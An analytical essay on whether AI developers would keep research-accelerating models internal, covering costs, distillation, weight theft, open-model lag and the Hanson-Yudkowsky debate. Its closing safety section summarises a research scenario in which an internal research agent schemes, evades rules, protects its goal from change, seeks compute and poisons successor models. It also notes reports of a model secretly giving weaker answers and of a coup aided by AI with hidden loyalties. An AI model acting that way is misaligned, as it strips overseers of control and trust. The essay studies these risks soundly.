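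A more basic problem is that the third premise weighs the value of slowing rivals against the loss of all sales, although rivals are only a few of the customers. A developer can close rivals' accounts, as Anthropic did with OpenAI, or block the kind of work that builds competing models. Anthropic expected its original limits on frontier AI development to affect about 0.03% of Fable 5's traffic. If profit is proportional to traffic, even on the full $2 billion a month the limits would cost around $600,000 a month. They would pay for themselves if they slowed rivals by only 1% and a month of lead was worth $60 million.

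So the three premises support keeping a system from rivals much better than keeping it from everyone. Withholding it from everyone makes sense only if narrower limits fail, for example because rivals get access through other customers or train their own models on the outputs. Narrower limits also do harm that the traffic figures don't measure, such as the distrust that followed when researchers learned that Fable 5 might secretly give them worse answers.

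### The chips that customers would have used

Withholding a system also frees some computing power for research. If less than a third of Anthropic's compute served customers, ending all sales would have increased its research compute by at most about half. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithms would then have improved about 20% faster, but Anthropic would have lost all its revenue. Withholding only the newest model would free far fewer chips, because customers who switched to an older model would still need chips to run it.

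These chips would have to be extraordinarily productive in research to justify the loss. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on computing for customers brought in more than five dollars of revenue. A company that can rent more chips also doesn't need to take them from its customers, and taking them would save it at most the rent. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Anthropic blamed a lower margin in the third quarter mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than its usual supply. This suggests that Anthropic could still get more chips, but at a premium. Since m already includes the ordinary cost of the chips as a saving, only the premium belongs on the other side of the formula.

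The computing power freed by not serving customers could make withholding a system worth more than selling it if no more chips were available at any reasonable price. Such a shortage could happen during an intelligence explosion, when every developer would want far more chips than factories could supply.

### Revenue that pays for the next data centre

Losing profit also slows research at a developer that spends its revenue on chips, an effect the formula has so far left out. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research compute cost roughly $1 billion a month. If it had lost $500 million a month in profit and cut research compute by the same amount, Greenblatt's formula implies that its progress would have been about 18% slower. If access would have made rivals 10% faster, withholding would have slowed Anthropic more than it slowed them, and Anthropic's lead would have shrunk.

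Anthropic would not have needed to make that cut, because it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz reports that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and its adjusted margin was 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion a quarter. At that rate, the cash would last about two years without any revenue, so Anthropic could easily afford to hold back one model for a few months.

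Anthropic's obligations make a longer period much harder. Tully counts $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel, and Mowshowitz puts total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Forlini quotes Anthropic's statement that its ability to build frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". The company also has less money to spare than the adjusted figures suggest. According to Sacra, it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026, and revenue fell from 2.08 times compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter to 1.72 times in the third.

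A developer inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, depends less on selling its models because its parent has other income. Such a developer may lose just as much profit by withholding a system, but the loss doesn't have to slow its research. If research ability becomes a reason to withhold whole systems, the richest companies can withhold them the longest.

### Whether investors would allow it

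Shareholders generally want revenue to grow, but at Anthropic they have little power to insist on it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Shareholders who objected to withholding a system could sell their shares, and new investors could refuse to buy any, but they probably couldn't force a release.

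Some investors might even approve of withholding a system. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If he is right, anyone who buys the shares is betting on research as well as sales. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that two younger companies built around recursive self-improvement have also raised money: Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million and Inherent raised $50 million. These are large sums for start-ups, but $650 million would have paid for less than two weeks of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. Investors have not yet shown that they would fund research on Anthropic's scale without sales.

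### A rival that releases first

Withholding a system doesn't slow rivals if they can buy an equally good one from someone else. Suppose two developers have comparable systems and several others lag behind. If one leader sells its system, the laggards speed up, and the other leader gives up sales for no benefit by withholding. Each leader then has a reason to sell if it expects the other to. Even if both withheld, each could gain by selling first, because it would have the whole market for a while. They might both hold back if they valued their lead over the laggards highly enough, but neither could be sure that the other would keep withholding.

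Anthropic has accepted a version of this reasoning for safety restrictions. *Anthropic warns of AI losing human control, calls for global pause* reports that in 2026 the company weakened one of its safety pledges so that it would stop holding back a powerful model once competitors were close to having an equivalent. The motive for withholding was to prevent harm, but the same logic applies to protecting a lead, since a company can't do either alone once someone else offers the same capability.

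Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think their companies can't safely slow down alone. Competition might therefore stop a developer from pausing, but it need not stop one from withholding a system, because the developer can continue its research at full speed. Competition does make withholding more expensive, because customers can buy from another company instead.

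The number of competitors matters too. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer far ahead should sell its model at a high price, while developers that are roughly level should compete on the products they build with their models. A developer with a narrow lead, like OpenAI or Anthropic in July 2026, might do best to keep its top model and use it to build software that others can't. This motive differs from denying rivals research tools, since the move mostly hurts software firms and still leaves the developer with something to sell. But Big Technology thinks it would probably destroy the revenue from selling access to models, and calls the scenario unlikely. That week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

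### Selling a weaker version

Parker Whitfill, who also co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks, thinks companies will most likely use their best models internally and release significantly less capable ones. One reason is that if a company released its best model, a fast follower, a rival that catches up by using a leader's results, could use it to build the next one without paying for the research in between.

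The break-even formula shows why this is attractive. Suppose, again only for illustration, that selling the full system would make rivals 1.3 times as fast, while selling a weaker version would make them 1.1 times as fast and still earn 90% of the profit. Switching to the weaker version denies rivals 0.2 months of progress each month and costs a tenth of the profit, so it is worthwhile if a month of lead is worth more than half of the full system's monthly profit. Withdrawing the weaker version too would deny rivals another 0.1 months and cost the remaining 90%, so it is worthwhile only if a month of lead is worth more than nine times that monthly profit. Between those two values, selling the weaker version is the best choice.

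The result depends on customers caring less than rivals do about the last bit of capability. That is plausible for customers who want routine code or document summaries, but less so for the big companies that provide most of the revenue. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, account for 74% of Anthropic's sales. Many of them could switch to a rival's stronger model.

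Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 partly fits this pattern. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff use it "heavily" alongside Mythos 5, and Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. But Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and it did not mention rivals.

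### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release systems that could significantly speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five came from other technology companies, a start-up and nonprofits.

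Field and colleagues found seven participants through published work on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. They looked for people who disagreed, but the sample was not random, and people willing to talk about this subject for an hour had probably thought about it more than most researchers.

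The paper gives two different counts of participants who expected withholding. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the results, of the 20 participants who addressed the question clearly, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six gave more nuanced answers.

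The two figures measure different things. Someone who expects companies or governments to reserve more systems for themselves might also think that customers would get weaker versions, or that companies would differ. That person could be among the 17 but not among the ten who simply expected internal use. Adding all six nuanced answers to the ten gives only 16, and Field and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 17. The ten are a better measure of support for the argument that companies would keep these systems internal. They make up half of those with a clear answer and 40% of everyone interviewed. This count is also slightly uncertain, because Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories.

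The reasons are more useful than the totals. The table shows how many transcripts contained each one.

| Reasons to keep the system internal | Transcripts | Reasons to release it | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and the spread of capabilities | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
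| | | Value in the hands of specialised customers | 4 |
| | | Secrets will get out anyway | 3 |

Participants could give reasons on both sides, so the counts don't show how many people favored each. Competitive advantage and financial pressure came up almost equally often, roughly as one would expect if m and v are hard to compare. One participant who expected internal use said that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that ratio, research would be a better use of chips than serving customers, who brought Anthropic about five dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing. But the ratio is a guess about future systems, and a company that could achieve it would do better to rent more chips than to drop its customers.

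A start-up founder disagreed, arguing that people overestimate the chance that developers will keep models secret, because "holding a model back is expensive" and companies must show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a frontier developer argued that such developers know so little about other fields that they have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world. This is a strong argument against withholding a model completely. A drug company, for example, may get far more value from a model than the developer could by trying to discover drugs itself, and the developer can charge for part of that value.

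Others expected the government to step in. One thought that if a company kept such a system to itself, "the FBI would raid them", while others imagined evaluations and compulsory access for government agencies. The formula has no term for government intervention, but the risk of losing control of the system would make withholding it less attractive.

Field and colleagues defined the systems broadly for participants, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. Claude Fable 5.2 meets that definition, and anyone can now buy access to it. The six nuanced answers have held up best so far. Some of those participants expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the full capability in-house, and others expected companies to differ. The prediction that companies would use such systems only internally could still come true for much stronger ones.

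Company researchers and academics were divided over whether AI research would take off, which bears mainly on the first premise. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through steady improvements. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles, such as getting AI to produce original ideas, and more of them doubted that growth would be explosive. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

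Company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work, with encouragement from their leaders. One attributed their difference with academics to having seen first-hand how fast the models had improved and how many earlier objections had proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that a colleague who raised the idea might seem "a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate it. A year later, METR's findings at Anthropic fit the company researchers' expectations of acceleration better than the academics' doubts, though the steady trend Google DeepMind reported in October does not.

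## Whether a developer can keep the lead it withholds

A developer that closes rivals' accounts, or keeps a system off the market, gains an advantage only as long as rivals can't get the same ability some other way. If its advances reach everyone else within weeks, research speeds up across the industry and nobody pulls far ahead. But a developer that keeps them to itself for a year or two while its own research accelerates might end up alone at the frontier.

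### Copied answers

Any model on sale is exposed to distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those from ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

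By September the numbers were much larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges in a single Alibaba campaign, aimed at the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Some of the copying used transcripts of other people's conversations, bought from resellers. A follower can therefore collect a model's answers without an account, which weakens the easier kind of gating that only shuts out competitors.

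Most of these accusations come from companies with a commercial interest in making them. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the charges an attempt to hold China back. US government agencies have also accused six Chinese firms. But *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

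Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation lets a follower reach a given level with several times less compute. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its reasoning model R1, one scored 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 71.5%, and a much smaller one scored 33.8%. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough for this kind of training, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distilled models often do worse outside the tests they were tuned for, and a follower still has to do its own large-scale trial-and-error training to get good reasoning. Guyot (2026), in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, likewise concludes that copying cuts some costs but doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted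 slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

Outsiders cannot distill a model that only staff use, because they cannot collect its answers to train on. But Chen and Zhang describe a June letter in which Anthropic claimed that distillation was helping China reach the abilities of the restricted Mythos Preview. This is plausible, because a follower that copies the last public model has a better starting point for its own work. Withholding the newest model therefore slows followers that rely on distillation, but does not stop them.

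### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself. Stealing a released model still leaves the thief months behind, as Delaney and Acharya point out, so a thief who wants to catch up has to steal an internal one. Withholding a system therefore probably makes it a more attractive target.

Delaney and Acharya list several breaches. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. These breaches exposed one developer's methods and another's unreleased systems, though neither was a theft of weights.

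The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers. The first would deter amateur hackers, and the fifth would stop the world's most capable attackers. In 2025, Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second level. Companies may have improved their security since then, but the second level is not nearly enough to keep out a determined government.

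Stolen weights also go out of date. The thief starts with the leader's model, but probably has fewer chips to run it on, and will miss the next improvement unless the break-in continues.

### People and published ideas

Researchers can spread a developer's methods when they change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but notes that people move the other way too. Leading developers can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Someone who leaves can explain a training method but can't take the chips or the agents that ran the experiments. If agents take over more of the research, departures may matter less.

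Published results spread further. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. *How far behind are open models?* puts only 4.3 months between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1, even though OpenAI had hidden its models' full reasoning so that competitors couldn't train on it. DeepSeek may have trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used, though Epoch AI's compute figure for OpenAI's model is a guess.

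Once people know that something can be done, they put more effort into doing it, an effect Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. An announcement can therefore help rivals even if the model stays inside the company. Anthropic's test results for Mythos Preview showed every competitor how large an improvement was possible. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months for a training run. The leaders also read the open literature, so they get ideas from followers too.

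### Rivals who get there on their own

Competitors at a similar level may not need to copy anything. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, singles out two models from April 2026 for some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had ever seen. They were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI put on sale sixteen days after Anthropic announced its model. The two jumps may not have been equal, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have copied its own from a restricted model in that time.

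General test scores were also close. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had released by late April scored within about four points of one another on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If a developer withholds a system in such a market, its nearest rivals may soon have a similar one anyway.

Developers further behind take longer to catch up. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Ruberry reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. If so, within six months anyone could download a model with an ability that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release in April. Z.ai is among the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation,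 so outsiders cannot tell how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from independent work.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are a useful test because their developers use every available route to keep up with richer companies. Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate was three months, and the difference is too small to show that the leaders are pulling away. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has later figures for particular skills.

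| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months, or 7 index points |
| Open and closed models, overall, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
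| Chinese and American models, overall, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The lag is longer in cyber than overall, and cyber is also where Anthropic restricts its models most. But the long lag probably predates the restrictions rather than resulting from them, because AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

These comparisons start from the day a closed model becomes public, but Anthropic's staff had a model comparable to Fable 5 about three and a half months before its release. If open models match Fable 5 four months after its release, they will be about seven and a half months behind Anthropic's staff.

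Without any leaks, the lag would probably be much longer. In the growth model, if two companies never learn from each other and one always has ten times the other's research inputs, the leader's software is better in the long run by a factor of 10^r. If r is 1, the leader's software is ten times better, a gap that takes about two years to close at the recent pace of software efficiency tripling each year. Epoch AI puts the real difference in compute at roughly tenfold, yet the lag is months. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that followers get much of their progress from the leaders.

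Newer open models are also more useful than older ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue.

### The fast-follower argument

Parker Whitfill doubts some people's expectation that recursive self-improvement will lock in the leader's position. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. If a fast follower then gets access to GPT-8 and uses it to train GPT-9, the follower takes the lead after spending far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. If each generation cost $10 billion to develop, OpenAI would have spent $20 billion to get from GPT-6 to GPT-8, while the follower would have paid only for access to GPT-8.

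MiniMax has already behaved somewhat like this. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Whitfill's example shows that a leader's past spending on research doesn't protect it. The example is less convincing about how the follower gets ahead. OpenAI had GPT-8 first, so it can start on GPT-9 earlier and probably with more chips. The follower overtakes OpenAI only if it trains its model faster or OpenAI stops to do something else.

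Withholding GPT-8 stops a follower from catching up by buying access to it or distilling it. The follower has to start from GPT-7 and build its own GPT-8. If OpenAI released each generation only after the next one was working inside the company, a follower that relied on buying access or distilling would always be a generation behind. A milder option is to sell GPT-8 but limit how much each customer can use it, which would help if automated research takes a lot of computing power.

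This reply depends on the developer being willing to give up the sales. Giving them up doesn't stop a thief or affect a competitor that can build its own GPT-8.

### The same lag can hide a growing gap

A follower's lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, while the capability gap is how much better the leader is today. The two can give quite different impressions of how far behind a follower is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of model ability, matching GPT-5.4, which had been released only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

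When progress speeds up, the same lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability. On Anthropic's capability index, a four-month lag meant a gap of about 5 points at the old rate of progress and means nearly 10 at the more recent one. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raises research productivity by 9%. If so, researchers with the leader's model would be 1.6 times as productive as those with the follower's at the old rate, and 2.3 times as productive at the more recent one.

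The follower may speed up too. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and then doubles its speed. The table shows where the two stand a year later, with the gap measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Follower's speed, compared with the old pace | Capability gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 months of old-pace progress | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 10 | 5 months |
| 1.67 | 8 | 4 months |
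| 2 | 4 | 2 months |

In the third row, the gap has doubled, though the unchanged lag makes the follower seem to be keeping up. In the last row, the follower accelerates as much as the leader, so the gap stays the same. The lag halves because the leader covers the same distance in half the time. To catch up completely within the year, the follower would have to work at about 2.3 times the old pace.

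A follower that mainly copies is probably near the third row. It advances when the leader releases something, and its lag depends on how long copying takes. A follower with good research agents of its own can do better, but those agents need chips. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more of the best AI researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the difference in compute stays the same.

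### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In blog posts from 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one project could pull far ahead. Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable.

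The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse and working hypertext in the 1960s, partly to build better tools with them. The tools did not make the team radically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

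Hanson applied the same reasoning to AI by distinguishing a system's architecture, its few most important design features, from its content, the many small parts that fill it. If AI improves mainly through better content, and developers share standards, improvements spread by trade and copying. The whole sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project getting far ahead. Getting far ahead through architecture would take a long series of powerful insights. Even twenty insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would improve it only by a factor of a million, which he thought nowhere near enough to take over the world.

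Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that improvements would tend to stay where they were made. Two AIs with different designs would store what they learned in different forms and could not easily exchange it. An AI could also change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. Once it was good enough to redesign itself, each improvement would help it make the next, and it would keep the accumulated gains.

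Yudkowsky said that his argument would hold even if the rise took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have the remaining year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that maintaining security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

Today's industry fits Hanson's view of copying much better than Yudkowsky's. Ordinary text turned out to be a format that very different models can share, so DeepSeek could transfer much of R1's ability to Alibaba's Qwen models simply by training them on R1's answers. No developer has kept a large general advantage for long. But frontier developers have made a lot of progress by doing something close to feeding raw data into the right architecture, which Hanson dismissed as a "pure fantasy" route to human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky was also right that a system able to do one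 demanding human job would probably have to be able to learn many others.

Some of the conditions in Hanson's own argument now favour the leading developers. He said that competitors become more unequal when, among other things, they have unequal resources and earlier wins help them win again. AI developers differ about tenfold in compute, and revenue from one model pays for the chips that train the next. Yudkowsky added that competitors share less when they think mainly of being first to a great prize. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report fit that description.

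The industry hasn't yet experienced improvement that is much faster than copying. At the speed of the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' worked example, a four-month lag would be more than eight doublings of software quality, or a factor of over 250. Even if leaks were as fast as they are today, the gap would then be very large, so Hanson could be right about copying and Yudkowsky could still be right about the outcome.

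### What lasting exclusivity would take

In the same worked example, progress takes 17 months to become ten times faster. A developer that wanted to have no rivals at the end of that period would have to keep its best models, and most of what its staff knew about building them, from leaking for about that long. Moderate security might be enough against ordinary companies, but protecting the weights from a government that wanted them badly enough would take something close to RAND's fifth security level. Delaney and Acharya think that would be prohibitively expensive for any single company. Completely isolated networks would also use up some of the lead by slowing research and putting off the people a developer wants to hire.

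The developer would also need a large advantage in computing power. If copying makes a follower's compute g times as effective, the leader needs more than g times the follower's compute to stay ahead. Epoch AI's "several-fold" could reasonably mean three to five, so the leader would need 75% to 83% of the two companies' combined compute. With four equal followers, a fivefold advantage over each takes only about 56% of the total. These figures are minimums because they leave out what followers gain from hired staff and published ideas.

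Anthropic meets this condition against some Chinese developers. It spent ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, so even if copying had multiplied their effective compute by five, Anthropic would still have had twice as much. Epoch AI thinks export controls make the compute gap between American and Chinese companies unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, smuggled chips, rented cloud computing and China's own chip production could narrow the gap.

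The leading American developers are probably much closer to one another in compute. OpenAI spent more than Anthropic in 2025, and Google has its own data centres and chips. None of them is likely to get three times as much compute as its nearest rival unless that rival runs out of money or a government steps in.

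## What keeping the strongest systems inside does to safety and power

Even a lead of a few months matters to people outside the industry. While a developer keeps a system to itself, criminals can't use it, but researchers and officials who might notice problems with it can't either. Gating also doesn't limit the company's own use of the system. Whether gating makes people safer therefore depends on whether the main danger comes from customers or from inside the company.

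### What the extra time is good for

Keeping the strongest systems inside most clearly benefits defenders. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Fixing flaws replaced finding them as the bottleneck. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that a freely downloadable model rivalled Mythos at hacking, so defenders had a head start of slightly less than six months. How much this helped depends on how many of the flaws people had repaired by then, which has more to do with staff and software updates than with AI.

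A delay of a few months may give defenders enough time in software but not in biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can speed up both attack and defence in cybersecurity. AI might also design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. A short delay does little to help with this unless governments use it to prepare. A developer worried about biological weapons therefore has reason to restrict the relevant abilities for much longer, and it can still sell access to the model's other abilities.

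Gating also gives the developer time to test. The most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only after Anthropic's staff began using it. If the company had released the model to customers at the same time, they would have encountered that behaviour too. But staff encountered it on the company's own systems, where an agent often has wider permissions than a customer's chatbot.

### What outsiders can no longer see

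Companies may also have less reason to make an internal model safe, because customers and journalists can punish them for a bad product but rarely hear about a bad internal tool. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, add that safeguards often make a model less capable, so companies may face pressure to weaken them for internal use. They had little public evidence about what companies did. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that keeping a model internal removes the information that user reports, independent research and competitors' scrutiny would produce after a release, whether or not the developer wanted it.

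Outsiders can test a model without a public release. Government organisations tested Mythos Preview, and METR studied Anthropic's internal data. This answers much of the objection to gating, but the company chooses the testers and can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Independent researchers who use a released model through ordinary accounts don't have to negotiate what they may report.

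Secrecy could also leave governments and the public with less time to prepare. Stix and colleagues give the example of a company whose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. If automated research raised the annual gain to ninefold, a year of progress at the old pace would take six months. They call this a tripling of the rate, but measured by the time the same progress takes, it is only a doubling, because 9 is 3 squared. Tripling the speed would require a 27-fold annual gain, and the same progress would then take four months. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic, measured by test scores instead of efficiency, has already sped up about twofold, and outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to give METR access.

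A company can restrict a model and still publish its test results, as Anthropic did in April. Publishing them warns the public but also shows rivals what is possible. A company that fears misuse loses fairly little by explaining what its model can do, but a company protecting a research lead has a reason to say as little as possible. Gating to prevent misuse is probably safer than immediate general release if outsiders can test the model. The safety argument for gating is much weaker when a company restricts the ability to do AI research, because the company's own use of that ability may be the most consequential.

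### Whether the developer controls the system

The case for gating assumes that the company decides what its system does. That assumption can be false even if the company controls every account and server.

Stix and colleagues start from misalignment, where a system's goals differ from those its developers intended. This can happen when training rewards the wrong behaviour by mistake, or when a system that behaved well in training meets situations unlike any it has seen. A misaligned system might then engage in scheming, which means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". One reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any ambitious aim. More computing power and staying switched on both help with most projects, so a system could seek them without anything like greed or fear.

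Internal research agents may have the means to act on such goals. A customer's chatbot usually can't access the company's servers, but Kwon and Casper explain that an internal system may be able to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. If it also reviews code, it may learn how the company monitors it.

In the scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, a company gives an AI system the broad mission to "improve AI R&D". Control then slips away in stages:

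1. The system cuts the cost of training to a third. Its developers are impressed and give it harder projects, more resources and more freedom.
2. It runs into obstacles. Ethics reviews and legal questions delay its experiments, and some people try to change its goal.
3. It concludes that it needs more power, that it may get round human rules for the sake of the mission, and that it must protect its goal from interference.
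4. Whenever it succeeds by quietly avoiding a rule or securing extra resources, that success reinforces the behaviour.
5. Gaining power and evading oversight become lasting aims. The system hides them until it has so much computing power, and so much influence over other AI systems, that people may be unable to take back control.

The most plausible part is that training reinforces bad habits. Developers reward results, so if a shortcut improves the result and nobody notices, training makes the shortcut more likely. It is far more speculative that a habit of taking shortcuts would grow into a secret, long-term plan. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen only incompetent forms of scheming, in controlled settings. Chan and colleagues have since cited incidents in which AI agents went beyond the limits of developers' tests.

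A hidden plan would also have to survive the model's replacement, since developers train new models every few months. Normally the old model's goals would disappear with it. Automated research makes them easier to pass on, because the old model helps produce the code and data used to train the new one. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. Anthropic describes how misalignment could also grow without a plan, if the rare misalignment of today's models becomes more frequent and less understood with each generation. It also considers the possibility that well-aligned models discover better safety methods, or are wise enough to halt development if they don't.

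Automation can weaken human oversight even if no model schemes. Agents can write code faster than people can read it, and Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems.

One response is to have AI check the work of AI. Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they take effect. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had all passed the checks in place at the time, so the estimate is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer, but not for removing the human ones. Most bugs are also accidents, and a reviewer built from the same model as the one that wrote the code may share its blind spots or, in the worst case, its goals.

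Gating does little to reduce the risk from a misaligned model. It limits the number of places where the model can act, but the copies inside the company may have the widest permissions and the fewest safeguards. Selling the model wouldn't solve the problem either, because the company would go on using it internally. More relevant precautions include limits on what agents can change, isolated networks, and monitoring that the agents can't alter.

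### Power in one company

In the second scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, the AI follows its instructions, and the danger comes from the people who give them. If a company sped up its research through software alone, outsiders would see no sudden expansion of data centres to warn them. The company could then use its AI workforce to outcompete firms in almost any industry, perhaps before regulators had time to investigate. Employees would have less leverage than usual because the company would need few of them.

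The company could gain political power gradually if a government came to depend on its systems for important operations and advice. A small group could also seize power. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the company's next model. Such a group might hack automated military systems, or exploit AI systems with hidden loyalties that make them follow illegal orders. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or talk, but AI systems could replace most of them.

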